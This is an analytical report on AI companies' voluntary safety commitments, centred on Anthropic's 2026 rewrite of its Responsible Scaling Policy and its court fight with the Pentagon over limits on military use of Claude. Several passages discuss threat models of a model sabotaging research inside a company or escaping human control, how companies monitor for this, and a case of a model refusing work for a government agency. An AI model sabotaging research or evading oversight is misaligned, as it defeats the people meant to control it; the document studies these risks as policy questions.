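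Small changes in these scores mean little, because the institute also changed its indicators. Each overall score is an average across 37 indicators, so it may not reflect the loss of even a company's most burdensome commitment. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause. The reviewers criticised the decision and asked the company to reverse it, yet its overall score was slightly higher than in July 2025.

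Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) points out that the institute has views of its own. It has long campaigned for strong action against catastrophic risks, and several of its reviewers share its concerns. Mistral complained that the index penalises companies that publish their model weights, arguing that its customers can add whatever safeguards they need. That fairly describes how businesses use such models, but a malicious user can leave the safeguards out.

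The four lowest scorers, Alibaba, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral, did not answer the institute's survey. Companies with little to report may be less willing to answer, but not answering also leaves reviewers with less evidence of good practice, so either way the index partly measures openness.

This is a problem for both sets of scores. A company gets no credit for protecting its weights well if it doesn't disclose that it does, and it may score highly for publishing a good policy that it ignores. King and Lenox could check chemical companies' promises against government records of their emissions, but researchers have no comparable record of how often AI companies skip a test or overrule their safety staff. Low scores are still informative when the promise was to publish something, as with the Seoul frameworks, but high scores are much weaker evidence that a company's models are safe.

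The index might also improve conduct by embarrassing companies that do badly. The institute's Max Tegmark told Axios that the index was affecting discussions inside companies, and that more than half now answer the survey, whereas hardly any were interested at first. This shows that companies care about their grades, though answering a survey is a much smaller commitment than delaying a model.

### Two disputes about lateness

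On 25 March 2025 Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro, then its most capable model, without a model card. Model cards describe a model's abilities and safety tests. Google published a short card about three weeks later and fuller safety results at the end of April. It said the release was experimental and that it had tested the model beforehand. That August, sixty British parliamentarians signed an open letter accusing Google of breaking its Seoul commitments, which Google said it was honouring.

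The wording of the pledge favours Google. The signatories agreed to assess risks before deploying a model and to report publicly on its abilities and limits, but they set no deadline for the report, and a late report does not prove that the tests were late. The critics have a better case on the pledge's purpose, because outsiders can't object to a release in time if the evidence arrives weeks afterwards. Calling the release experimental is also a poor excuse, because the public can use the model and the Seoul text makes no exception for experiments.

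The label did matter under Google's own rules. When a model had reached a threshold, the framework then in force required a review of the safety case only before "general availability", so Google could release an experimental version first. In September 2025 Google closed most of the gap that the dispute had exposed by promising a risk assessment before a new frontier model's first external deployment. There is no evidence that the criticism caused this change. Version 3.1 of the framework allows exceptions for low-risk releases, such as those to a few trusted testers. Google still did not commit to publishing the assessment's results by the day of release.

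The case against xAI is stronger. It published a draft framework on 10 February 2025, the day the French summit opened. The draft applied only to models that xAI was not yet developing, and xAI promised a revised version within three months. It missed that date and published the finished framework on 20 August, six weeks after releasing its Grok 4 model.

xAI could argue that a draft met the Seoul deadline. But the signatories had agreed to use their frameworks to demonstrate how they were keeping the other commitments, and a draft that left out xAI's existing models could not do that. xAI also broke a second deadline that it had chosen for itself.

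There is little sign that either company lost business because it was late. No government fined them, and both later won agreements to supply the Pentagon's classified networks. Mistral and Z.ai had still not published frameworks in June 2026, sixteen months after the deadline, and the pledge gave nobody the power to enforce it.

### Chinese developers

Zhipu, now called Z.ai, was the only company from mainland China among the original Seoul signatories. In December 2024, seventeen Chinese companies, including Alibaba, DeepSeek and Zhipu, signed separate safety commitments drawn up by a Chinese industry association. They promised to set up safety teams, red-team their models, protect data and infrastructure, and be more open about what their models can do.

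These promises resemble the White House commitments more than the Seoul ones. They cover general good practice, but the companies did not agree to publish thresholds at which they would stop developing or releasing a model. According to the Future of Life Institute, none of Z.ai, Alibaba and DeepSeek has published a framework. The institute attributes their ratings largely to Chinese regulation rather than to the companies' own choices. Its reviewers called it "complete passivity" to leave the most serious risks entirely to government guidance.

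A company without a published framework can still behave safely because the law requires it, and publishing one doesn't guarantee good conduct. But companies without frameworks can also affect those that have them. Under Google's framework, a capable public model with few safeguards is a reason to accept more risk from Google's own models. If DeepSeek or Alibaba, neither of which signed the Seoul pledge, released such a model, Google, which did sign, could lower its standard in response.

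## Anthropic makes its pause depend on competitors, 2026

On 24 February 2026 Anthropic withdrew its promise to stop training and releasing models whenever its safeguards fell behind. It now promises to delay a model in only two situations, and both depend on how its competitors are doing. Anthropic gave competition as a reason for the change, which it had not done in its earlier revisions.

### What Anthropic took out and put in

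Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) called the policy "a public commitment not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) instead lists separately, for each of four thresholds, what the company plans to do regardless of its competitors and what it thinks the whole industry would have to do to keep the risk low.

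| Threshold | Anthropic's own plan | Its recommendation for every developer |
|---|---|---|
| A model significantly helps people with basic scientific training make known chemical or biological weapons | Keep ASL-3 safeguards or better | Make a strong argument that individuals and small teams will not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe |
| A model significantly helps expert teams make new weapons of this kind | Apply safeguards as strong as ASL-3 to more uses, and advise policymakers | Make the same argument for well-resourced teams, probably with security against state hackers |
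| A widely trusted model could carry out sabotage that makes a later catastrophe more likely | Report on the model's abilities and behaviour, and on how the company monitors it | Make a strong argument that the model will not do so |
| A model automates or dramatically speeds up the work of large research teams in fields such as AI | Carry out security research, log all critical development work, test models' behaviour and publish reviewed reports | Make a strong argument that neither outsiders, insiders nor the model itself will cause a catastrophe |

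Anthropic expects to meet its own recommendations on known weapons and sabotage. It makes no such prediction for new weapons, and says it "cannot unilaterally make guarantees" for automated research. At the automated research threshold, it recommends that companies guard against malicious insiders with the highest access, including the chief executive. Since May 2025, its own ASL-3 standard has not covered the best-placed insiders.

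GovAI's analysis identifies further losses. The old policy required Anthropic to show that it had reduced the risks from any model able to do a junior AI researcher's job, and the new one does not. Security against state hackers is now only a recommendation. Anthropic also removed nuclear and radiological weapons from the policy without explanation. But it kept all its existing safeguards, so the promises it gave up were about more capable models.

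In place of those promises, Anthropic offered more disclosure. Its Frontier Safety Roadmap is a public list of goals that it calls "not hard commitments" and grades itself on. Anthropic says it will try not to lower a goal just because it cannot meet it. One goal was to build, by 1 January 2027, an internal method that was as good at finding jailbreaks as all the participants in its bug bounty programme combined. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026), the company finished this on 6 October, after comparing an automated system with the bounties it had run since April. This is some evidence that non-binding goals get work done, though Anthropic graded the result itself and did not have to hold back a product to achieve it.

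Anthropic also promised to publish a Risk Report every three to six months. In each report, it assesses the overall risk from its models and explains why it thinks the benefits justify that risk. The assessment includes any models Anthropic uses only internally that could be significantly more dangerous than its public ones. If Anthropic considers the industry's overall risk high and goes ahead partly because its own models add little to it, it must compare its models and safeguards with its rivals' and describe what it has done to encourage regulation. If that argument plays a major role in the decision, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must both approve the report. Anthropic can therefore still cite careless rivals as a reason to go ahead, but unlike OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, it must do so openly.

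Anthropic must get an outside review of a Risk Report only if the report covers a "highly capable" model and Anthropic has removed so much from the public version that readers cannot judge its conclusions. Version 3.0 defined a highly capable model as one that could compress two years of AI progress at the 2018–2024 pace into one year. The reviewer sees a nearly complete report, may have no financial interest in Anthropic, and publishes its findings. Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite at Anthropic, defended this high threshold in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026). He argued that an unreasonable reviewer could do the company great damage, and that few organisations were independent enough to do the review. But he conceded that the threshold should ideally be lower, and said Anthropic was already arranging a voluntary review of its first report.

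### The three commitments about competitors

Appendix A of the new policy contains three competitor-contingent commitments.

The first applies when Anthropic is in the lead, meaning that it has or will soon have a highly capable model and has "clear evidence" that no competitor will soon have one too. Anthropic will then delay development and release as needed until it can make a strong argument that it has contained the risk of catastrophe. To know that it is ahead, Anthropic would need information about models that its rivals are still training or using only in-house. The promise also ends if Anthropic loses its lead. If Anthropic led by six months and regarded anything under two months as insignificant, a complete halt could last only about four months, however little progress it had made on safeguards.

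The second commitment applies when competitors have strong safety measures. Anthropic must have "strong evidence" that every competitor that has a highly capable model, or will soon have one, can make a strong argument that it has contained the risk. Anthropic will then match or exceed those competitors' overall reduction of risk, and delay its own models until it does. To judge this, Anthropic would need good information about each rival's safeguards, including security measures that companies usually keep secret. Karnofsky expects that Anthropic would publish any strong evidence it found that its own models were safe, or offer to share it privately. This commitment suits the version of the two-company example in which a company earns more with safeguards only if its rival has them too.

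The third commitment applies when a competitor has a better safeguard. For example, a rival might demonstrate a filter that stops many more jailbreaks for the same amount of computing. Anthropic must have strong evidence that the safeguard reduces the main risks significantly more than its own equivalent, and must be able to introduce it for roughly what the competitor spent or less. Anthropic will then make "a significant effort" to catch up, but need not delay anything. This commitment needs the least evidence of the three, since it concerns one safeguard at one company, and it is the only one that does not require a highly capable model. GovAI welcomed it as support for a race to the top. The rival must already be using the safeguard, so Google's recommendation in April 2026 that some models need protection from its own employees would not trigger the commitment.

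### A case that none of them covers

Suppose Anthropic and two rivals, B and C, will all have highly capable models in the same month. B can make a strong argument that its model is safe, but C cannot because its filters fail against common jailbreaks. Anthropic has good filters but cannot yet show that its model will not sabotage research inside the company.

Anthropic is not in the lead, so the first commitment does not apply. The second does not apply because C's filters are weak. B has a better way of detecting sabotage, but suppose Anthropic would have to spend far more than B did to build it. Then the third commitment does not apply either, and Anthropic has made no promise to delay its model. It would still have to keep its ASL-3 safeguards and publish its analysis of the model's risks. If it relied heavily on a marginal-risk argument, the board and the Trust would also have to approve.

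Whether Anthropic can go ahead depends on C. If C abandoned its model or proved the model safe, Anthropic would have to wait until its own safeguards matched B's. Anthropic could go ahead if C were careless, but also if C merely kept its safeguards secret, because Anthropic would then lack strong evidence about them.

The example also shows that a rival's weak protection against one danger can free Anthropic from having to delay over a different one. C's weak filters make it easier for an attacker to use C's model, but they don't make sabotage by Anthropic's model less likely.

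The old policy also made an exception for cases where rivals were careless. The two policies differ most when Anthropic does not know what its rivals are doing.

| What Anthropic knows about its rivals | Version 2.2 | Version 3.0, for highly capable models |
|---|---|---|
| None of them is close | Have the required safeguards or pause | Make a strong safety argument or delay |
| All close rivals have strong safeguards | Have the required safeguards or pause | Match them or delay |
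| A close rival is dangerously careless | May lower the required safeguards | No promise to delay |
| Anthropic cannot tell | Have the required safeguards or pause | No promise to delay |

GovAI says Anthropic used to start from strict safeguards and could relax them if rivals were careless, whereas it now starts from weaker ones and strengthens them if rivals are careful or far behind. The change probably matters most when Anthropic lacks evidence about its rivals, because companies know little about one another's unreleased models. Karnofsky defends the new default on this ground. He argues that if Anthropic promised to pause whenever it lacked such evidence, it might have to make a large sacrifice "that nobody actually thinks is a good idea".

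### Anthropic's argument for the change

Anthropic argues that the overall risk depends on every developer, so one company cannot make the world safe by making its own models safe. This is true, but it doesn't mean one company's restraint achieves little. If the danger is that a model escapes human control, each careless company adds to it. A company in the lead adds more risk than one that is catching up, because nobody else offers an equally capable model. Mowshowitz thought Anthropic was arguably in the lead when it made the change.

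Anthropic argues that if it paused alone, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and careful developers would lose their ability to do safety research and influence policy. It concedes in the same paragraph that this situation "has not yet arisen", and still said so in July, so the argument is a forecast. It is quite convincing for a pause of several years, which Karnofsky thinks the old policy might have required, but much less so for a pause of several weeks. It also depends on careless companies being close behind. Karnofsky believes some are, but does not name them.

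Anthropic's policy describes a collective action problem, but Karnofsky writes that he does not think of the race as a coordination problem. He also denies that it is a prisoner's dilemma, a situation like the first two-company example, where both sides would gain from joint restraint. He argues that some companies would treat a rival's pause as an opportunity, but that is also true in a prisoner's dilemma. He would need to show that these companies would not want a joint pause either. If they would not, there is little chance that every rival will ever show the strong safeguards that the second commitment depends on.

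A lone pause might still do good by alerting governments. Researchers at GovAI think it would have been a credible signal that could have prompted joint action. Karnofsky thinks it would have made Anthropic look "deluded and over-alarmist" and helped its rivals raise money and recruit. He adds that whoever is winning a race is in the best position to propose a draw. He doesn't rule out a lone pause in the future, but thinks Anthropic cannot specify in advance when one would be wise.

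Anthropic's third point is that its capability thresholds proved ambiguous. According to Karnofsky, its evidence on biological risk was still inconclusive nine months after it activated ASL-3, and research ability was similarly hard to assess. Two weeks before the rewrite, Anthropic concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 could not do a junior researcher's job, but admitted that such conclusions were becoming harder to reach with confidence. Karnofsky describes "an enormous amount of pressure" to conclude that models were below the higher thresholds, because crossing one could have forced a ruinous pause. He does not think that this pressure led Anthropic to make any unreasonable decisions.

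This is good evidence of a flaw in the old policy, which gave Anthropic a strong reason not to find danger. Anthropic mostly dealt with the flaw by reducing the consequences of such a finding. It could also have let outsiders decide whether a model had crossed a threshold. In a second commentary, Mowshowitz endorses another critic's point that if Anthropic doesn't trust itself to measure the abilities that might trigger a pause, that is a reason to doubt self-governance in general. The new policy still has this problem. Two of the three commitments about competitors apply only to highly capable models, so Anthropic still has something to lose by deciding that it has one.

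Fourth, Anthropic wrote that governments had turned towards competitiveness and growth, and that safety discussions had made little headway at the US federal level. California, New York and the European Union had by then begun to require safety frameworks, but not the kind of pause that Anthropic had promised. Karnofsky agrees that the political climate was bad, but says this was already well known and did not prompt the revision. GovAI researchers argue that if only regulation can solve the problem, Anthropic should campaign for it harder than it had. Mowshowitz quotes a similar complaint from I.M.J. McInnis, who argued that political will depends partly on what AI companies tell the public. Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has since set out principles for legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026).

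Finally, Anthropic argues that no company can achieve the highest safeguards alone. It quotes the research organisation RAND, whose scale of security for model weights has SL5 as its top level. RAND judged that SL5 is "currently not possible" and will probably require help from national security agencies. Anthropic's leaders thought there was a reasonable chance that models would cross the next thresholds within two years. Karnofsky saw no way to protect the weights from states by then without a pause or something close to one.

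This is probably the best of the five points, but the RAND quotation is about SL5. GovAI equates the old ASL-4 security standard with SL4, one level lower. Anthropic also had not yet faced a requirement it could not afford, since ASL-3 had proved manageable. It withdrew the promise before keeping it became very expensive, so nobody found out whether Anthropic would have kept it.

Karnofsky also helps explain the 2025 dispute about insiders. He writes that some employees believed ASL-3 was meant to stop even technically sophisticated colleagues with authorised access from stealing the weights. He considers that goal unrealistic in the time Anthropic had. This supports the suspicion that feasibility influenced the decision to exclude such insiders, but does not prove it.

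The five points make a good case against promising to pause alone for years. They explain less well why Anthropic needed to replace the old exception, which already allowed it to relax its safeguards if a rival was careless. Karnofsky answers that staff could not work towards achievable and unachievable goals at the same time. He also feared that using the exception would teach other companies that they could scrap a promise as soon as it became inconvenient, without alarming anyone. GovAI's analysis adds that keeping the exception would have tempted Anthropic to understate how much risk its own models added. The new policy leaves some of that temptation, but the extra approvals and disclosures should reduce it.

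### What executives said about competition

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told TIME that it wouldn't help anyone if Anthropic stopped training models. He said unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", but denied that the change was a U-turn. He said that if all its competitors were "transparently doing the right thing", Anthropic would do at least as well as they did on catastrophic risk. Semafor noted that the chief executives of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had recently expressed similar doubts about slowing down alone.

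Karnofsky instead gives the policy's design flaws as the main reason. The two explanations overlap, because the pressure he describes came from the harm a pause would do to Anthropic, and that harm would be so great largely because rivals would carry on. Anthropic named competition between companies, whereas Google's leaders had spoken mainly of competition between countries when they dropped their weapons pledge. Anthropic's change is therefore the clearer case of commercial competition changing a safety standard.

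On the day of the announcement, the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, gave Amodei until the end of the week to relax Anthropic's limits on military use, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic revises AI safety pledge as competition heats up*. The Pentagon's pressure is unlikely to have caused the rewrite, because Karnofsky had been pushing for it since February 2025 and staff had been able to read similar drafts for at least three months.

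### Whether Anthropic broke a promise

Mowshowitz argues that Anthropic broke promises that people had relied on, and that this will make others less willing to trust or cooperate with AI companies. He still thinks Anthropic was right to admit the change early rather than silently break the promise later. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, considered the old policy unworkable and thinks Anthropic was right to abandon it, but wants to hold the company accountable for having made the promise.

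Much of the dispute is about what Anthropic's employees told people. In a comment on Karnofsky's post, Habryka recalled them saying on more than a dozen occasions that the policy bound them to the mast, like Odysseus passing the Sirens. Evan Hubinger, a researcher at Anthropic, once rebuked a critic for doubting that the policy made clear when the company would pause. Hubinger now says he meant only that the policy drew clear lines, and that Anthropic could always redraw them. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a researcher at Cambridge, argued that Anthropic had used its apparently firm commitments to dismiss critics, recruit people worried about safety, and make the case for voluntary promises when governments were more open to regulation.

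Drake Thomas, who works at Anthropic, disputed parts of this but agreed that the policy had played some role in recruitment. He also wrote that the policy's first version and many employees had presented "a much more ironclad view" of the commitments than was justified, and that this showed poor judgement. He included himself in the criticism.

Karnofsky argues that Anthropic always reserved the right to revise the policy, and that he never meant such policies to bring about a voluntary pause. When he and METR developed the idea in 2023, METR already suggested in its introduction an exception for cases where less careful developers rushed ahead. He accepts that people could easily get the impression that the policy was a binding promise, and that Anthropic is responsible for that. But he asks critics to judge the new policy on its merits, and says he has seen few specifics about who promised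 what and who relied on it. He has a personal interest, since he works for Anthropic and is married to its president, Daniela Amodei.

Researchers at GovAI disliked the revision at first, mainly because dropping the pause made it more likely that Anthropic would release models with unacceptable risks. But they had already doubted that Anthropic would pause, and on reflection they preferred honesty about the company's constraints to a commitment it would not follow in practice. They still thought Anthropic could have promised more on its own, such as a minimum level of staffing for the Roadmap's safety goals or board approval before releasing very capable models.

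Anthropic does not appear to have broken the letter of its policy, which it could revise and which contained an exception for careless rivals. But it let people believe that the promise was much firmer than it was, as both Karnofsky and Thomas admit. Anyone who took a job there because of the promise has a fair complaint. The episode also weakens the new commitments about competitors, because Anthropic can revise them by the same procedure. Karnofsky replies that changing the policy is not easy in practice, since his revision took a year of hard work, though he would like it to be somewhat easier.

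Anthropic lost credibility mostly among people who follow AI safety closely. None of these critics pointed to customers leaving. By November the company was preparing to sell shares to the public, according to the Swedish news site Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026).

Under the old policy, development could have halted when a model crossed a threshold, and the halt could have warned people of the danger. Chris Painter of METR told TIME he feared that without such thresholds, danger could build up gradually, with no single moment that would make people act.

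### Versions 3.1 to 3.4

Anthropic revised the policy four more times by July. In version 3.1, on 2 April, it said it remained free to pause even when none of the commitments about competitors applied. The passage remains in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which adds that in other cases the company "would strongly consider pausing" to make its models safer. This may reassure people about Anthropic's intentions, but it adds no obligation.

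Version 3.2, on 29 April, let the Long-Term Benefit Trust demand an external review of any Risk Report and required the Trust's approval of the reviewers, though Anthropic may keep the review private. This tightened the policy, because reviews no longer depend solely on the high threshold in version 3.0. Version 3.3, on 26 May, redefined the threshold for new chemical and biological weapons. A model now crosses it if it can replace the rare experts whom a well-funded team would otherwise have to recruit. The threshold covers weapons that could do at least as much harm as COVID-19, whereas version 3.0 had required far greater harm than that.

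The changes to the threshold for automated research matter more for competition, because it determines which models count as highly capable. In version 3.1, Anthropic clarified that AI must double the overall rate of progress, not just researchers' productivity. By version 3.4, on 8 July, a model would cross the threshold if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost, or if the company observed or expected a doubling of the rate of AI progress that plausibly came largely from automation.

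In Anthropic's example, better algorithms and more computing power normally make training nine times as effective each year, so doubling the rate of progress would mean two normal years' improvement in one, or 81-fold (9 × 9). But suppose a chip shortage cuts the normal yearly gain to threefold and AI tools raise it back to ninefold. AI has then doubled the rate compared with what it would have been (3 × 3), but overall progress is no faster than before the shortage. Under version 3.4, this would not count, because Anthropic wants the threshold to capture the start of a dramatic acceleration, which it admits has "proven difficult to operationalize". AI could therefore be doing much of a company's research before either promise to delay applies.

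Version 3.4 also cut access to complete Risk Reports from all staff with regular security clearance to at least 200 employees, though the rest still get a version with few redactions. But it required Anthropic to disclose every redaction in the public version. None of the four revisions restored the old promise.

Version 3.4 appears to be the latest. On 19 November Techkoll cited a Financial Times report that Anthropic had activated part of the policy, but Techkoll did not specify which part. It also reported that the Future of Life Institute was criticising Anthropic for racing towards AI that can build itself. If the activated part was the threshold for automated research, both promises to delay would become relevant for the first time, and their effect would depend on what Anthropic knew about its rivals.

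### Whether other companies followed

Researchers at GovAI feared that other companies would use Anthropic's decision as an excuse to weaken their frameworks without adding anything in return. There is no clear sign that any did. Meta is the most likely candidate by date because it reworded its rule on critical models less than three months after Anthropic's decision, but the new rule was not clearly weaker. Five months before Anthropic gave up its promise, Google had already dropped its wording about putting models on hold.

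Karnofsky hopes that other companies will copy Anthropic's Risk Reports and Roadmap, and that competition will then improve these documents. He doubts that any leading company would have paused for long because of a voluntary policy, so he sees little harm in companies admitting this. In March 2026, researchers at GovAI knew of no other company that gave such structured explanations for its decisions to proceed.

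## Anthropic's limits on military use and what they cost it

On 24 February 2026, the day it withdrew its promise to pause, Anthropic was also refusing to drop two restrictions on the American military's use of Claude, which barred lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. It kept both, and within days the government told its agencies to stop using Claude and declared the company a supply-chain risk, a label it normally reserves for suppliers with ties to foreign adversaries.

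### The two restrictions

The fullest account of the dispute is the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). American defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. The Pentagon gave Anthropic Top Secret clearance after vetting the company for 18 months, and in July 2025 the two signed a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic was the first frontier AI company to put its models on classified government networks, according to the National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*.

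Anthropic already gave the Pentagon more freedom than its ordinary customers. It allowed foreign intelligence analysis, offensive cyber operations, and weapons development, according to RedState's *DC Circuit Backs Pentagon in AI Showdown With Anthropic* (2026). The two restrictions existed only in the contract. Anthropic could not see what the Pentagon typed into Claude, and it could not alter or shut down a model after delivering it.

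In autumn 2025 Anthropic and the Pentagon discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's chatbot platform. The Pentagon told Anthropic to remove every restriction and accept "all lawful uses". Under this pressure Anthropic weakened its standard by agreeing to drop most of the restrictions, but it refused to drop the last two.

Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gave a different reason for each limit. On surveillance, he argued that a promise to obey the law would not be enough, because AI makes possible things that existing law was not written to address. On weapons, he argued that Claude was not yet reliable enough for a task where a mistake could be so grave. Better models could remove the objection to weapons use, but the objection to surveillance would remain until the law changed.

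According to Emil Michael, the Pentagon's undersecretary for research, Anthropic suggested in December that officials could call the company in real time to ask for an exception. Michael later described this as a demand for "an approval role in the operational decision chain". Anthropic was offering flexibility, but commanders have good reason not to want to call a supplier during an operation.

The Pentagon's doubts grew after an operation abroad in January, which press reports in the court record identify as the capture of Venezuela's leader, Nicolás Maduro. An Anthropic executive had questioned the use of Claude in the operation while talking to a software company that worked for the Pentagon. The record does not show whether the executive was worried about the law, ethics or Claude's ability to do the job. Amodei told the Pentagon that Anthropic did not object to the use.

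On 9 January Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, ordered his department to put an "any lawful use" clause in every contract for AI services. When he met Amodei on 24 February, he praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but said that the Pentagon had many other suppliers that had never raised them. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree, and threatened otherwise to either declare it a supply-chain risk or use the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel companies to supply it. The threats are hard to reconcile, because declaring Anthropic a risk implies that Claude is too dangerous to use, while compelling it to supply Claude implies that the Pentagon needs it.

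Amodei refused in public on 26 February, writing that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" give the Pentagon the access it wanted.

### How the government responded

At 3:47 p.m. on 27 February, before the deadline, Donald Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, giving those that depended on it up to six months to do so. Just over an hour later, Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military "may conduct any commercial activity with Anthropic". Read literally, his statement would have stopped a company that sells boots to the army from using Claude to answer customer emails. The Treasury, the State Department and several other agencies cut off access within about a week.

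On 2 March, Michael called Anthropic an "unacceptable national security threat" in a memo. Hegseth signed the formal designation the next day, using two laws that let the Pentagon exclude risky suppliers. On 4 March, Michael sent Amodei new contract language and wrote, "I think we are very close here." The next day, the Pentagon's chief information officer gave its offices 180 days to remove Anthropic's products and barred contractors from using them in Pentagon work.

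The government still wanted Anthropic's models. In April the National Security Agency and NASA began using Mythos, a new model Anthropic was offering for defensive cybersecurity, according to news reports that the court cited. After the talks collapsed, the Pentagon also used Claude in the war with Iran, according to a CNBC report quoted in Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026).

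### What competitors accepted

OpenAI announced its own Pentagon deal on 27 February, hours after the Pentagon said it would cut ties with Anthropic. OpenAI accepted "any lawful" use, as did xAI that winter and Google in April. OpenAI and the Pentagon said the deal included a "safety layer". In a memo to his staff, Amodei called this "safety theater" and accused both of lying about it. OpenAI had just taken a customer from his company, so his opinion is weak evidence about the contract.

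The table compares Anthropic's position with what is known of the OpenAI and Google contracts.

| | Anthropic's final position | OpenAI | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permitted uses | Lawful uses, except lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans | Any lawful use | Any lawful use |
| Wording on the two disputed uses | Forbidden | Not a condition beyond lawful use | "Should not be used for" domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight |
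| Control after delivery | None | Says it keeps full control of its safety filters | Helps adjust its filters at the government's request |

The terms differed in substance. If the Pentagon found a lawful way to analyse the movements of millions of Americans, using Claude to do it would break its contract, but using Gemini would not. The difference was smaller in practice because Anthropic could not see the prompts and would have learned of a breach only if someone told it. OpenAI's filters might stop a forbidden use that a contract would only make unlawful, if OpenAI sets them to block that use and keeps control of them. Outsiders cannot check whether it does either.

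Many employees of these competitors sided with Anthropic. Some from OpenAI and Google, acting in their personal capacities, filed a court brief supporting it.

### Two courts and two answers

Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March because each of the two laws has its own route of appeal. On 26 March the district court in California suspended Trump's order, Hegseth's ban on commercial dealings and the designation under one of the laws. On 8 April the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, declined to suspend the designation under the other law. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the appeals court weighed what it called a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against interfering with the military's choice of AI during a war.

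The final rulings also went in opposite directions. On 27 August Judge Rita Lin decided the California case mostly in Anthropic's favour. She found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing the company for its public criticism, and had given it no chance to respond beforehand. She wrote that the Pentagon could choose another supplier but could not impose sweeping penalties on one that criticised it.

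On 25 September the D.C. Circuit upheld the other designation by two votes to one in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Pentagon had "ample support" for regarding Claude as a national security risk.

The disagreement comes partly from the wording of the laws. The law in the California case concerns an "adversary" who might sabotage or "otherwise subvert" a system. The law in the Washington case, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act, concerns "any person" who might sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" it. Katsas held that Anthropic manipulates Claude by training it to refuse certain tasks, even if it does so with "noble intentions". Judge Karen Henderson dissented, arguing that "manipulate" should have a hostile sense here, as "sabotage" does, and that Congress had not meant the law for an American company that openly builds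 safety restrictions into its products.

The majority's reading covers many ordinary business practices. According to the National Law Review, the government could now designate a software company for being able to cut off customers who do not pay. OpenAI's safety filters would seem to be grounds for designation too, if a defence secretary objected to them.

The judges disagreed about free speech, and the wording of the laws does not explain why. Both courts considered that the Pentagon had kept negotiating after Amodei publicly criticised its position. Katsas inferred that the Pentagon did not mind the criticism and acted only because Anthropic refused a contract term. Lin inferred that the Pentagon could accept the refusal and was punishing Anthropic for the publicity. She pointed out that nobody had mentioned a supply-chain risk until the dispute reached the newspapers, and that Hegseth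 attacked Anthropic's "arrogance" in his announcement.

Lin's explanation fits the government-wide order and the ban on commercial dealings better, because a buyer who only wanted different terms would not have needed either. Katsas's explanation is more plausible for the narrower exclusion from Pentagon work, the measure his court was reviewing.

The courts also saw the technical risk differently. Lin found that Anthropic could not access a model once it was running on Pentagon systems. The government dropped its claim to the contrary, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). But Anthropic trains each new version, and Katsas thought it reasonable to fear that a "critical defense system" might "fail to engage" because of that training, as MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation* reported. There was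 little evidence for this fear. One known refusal involved the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the ordinary commercial model, and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix it. The Pentagon also tests every new version before using it. Still, tests could miss a refusal that occurs only in unusual situations, which are common in war.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, 2026). Two days later the request was still pending. Morse expected the court to grant it, noting that the court had reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three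 major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026).

For now, Trump's order and the ban on commercial dealings are not in effect, but contractors still may not use Claude in their work for the Pentagon. The National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* advises them to treat this restriction as in force. It is unclear whether it covers software a contractor uses across its whole business, such as an accounting program built on Claude, so some contractors may drop Anthropic altogether to be safe.

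Michael told CNBC on 20 November that Anthropic was still "definitely" a supply-chain risk. He complained that its terms ruled out battlefield management and weapons development. That complaint is hard to reconcile with the court record, in which the dispute was about only two uses, and with RedState's list of the uses Anthropic allowed.

### What Anthropic lost and what it feared losing

On 26 October, Anthropic filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a prospectus describing its finances and risks that a company must file before selling shares to the American public. Government contracts brought in less than 1% of its annual revenue, according to *Anthropic warns government views of its AI could affect business*, a Reuters report on the filing carried by Mint.

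The Pentagon agreement was also small relative to Anthropic's revenue. It was worth at most $200 million over two years, or $100 million a year. Anthropic's revenue was $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, or $32.6 billion a year at that pace, so losing the whole agreement would have cost it about 0.3% of its revenue.

Anthropic had much more to lose in sales to companies that work for the government, which do not count as government contracts. It told the California court that if all the measures took full effect, it would lose 50–100% of its revenue from defence contractors and similar clients, and its total revenue for 2026 would fall by "multiple billions of dollars". Even a $2 billion loss would be twenty times the yearly value of the Pentagon agreement.

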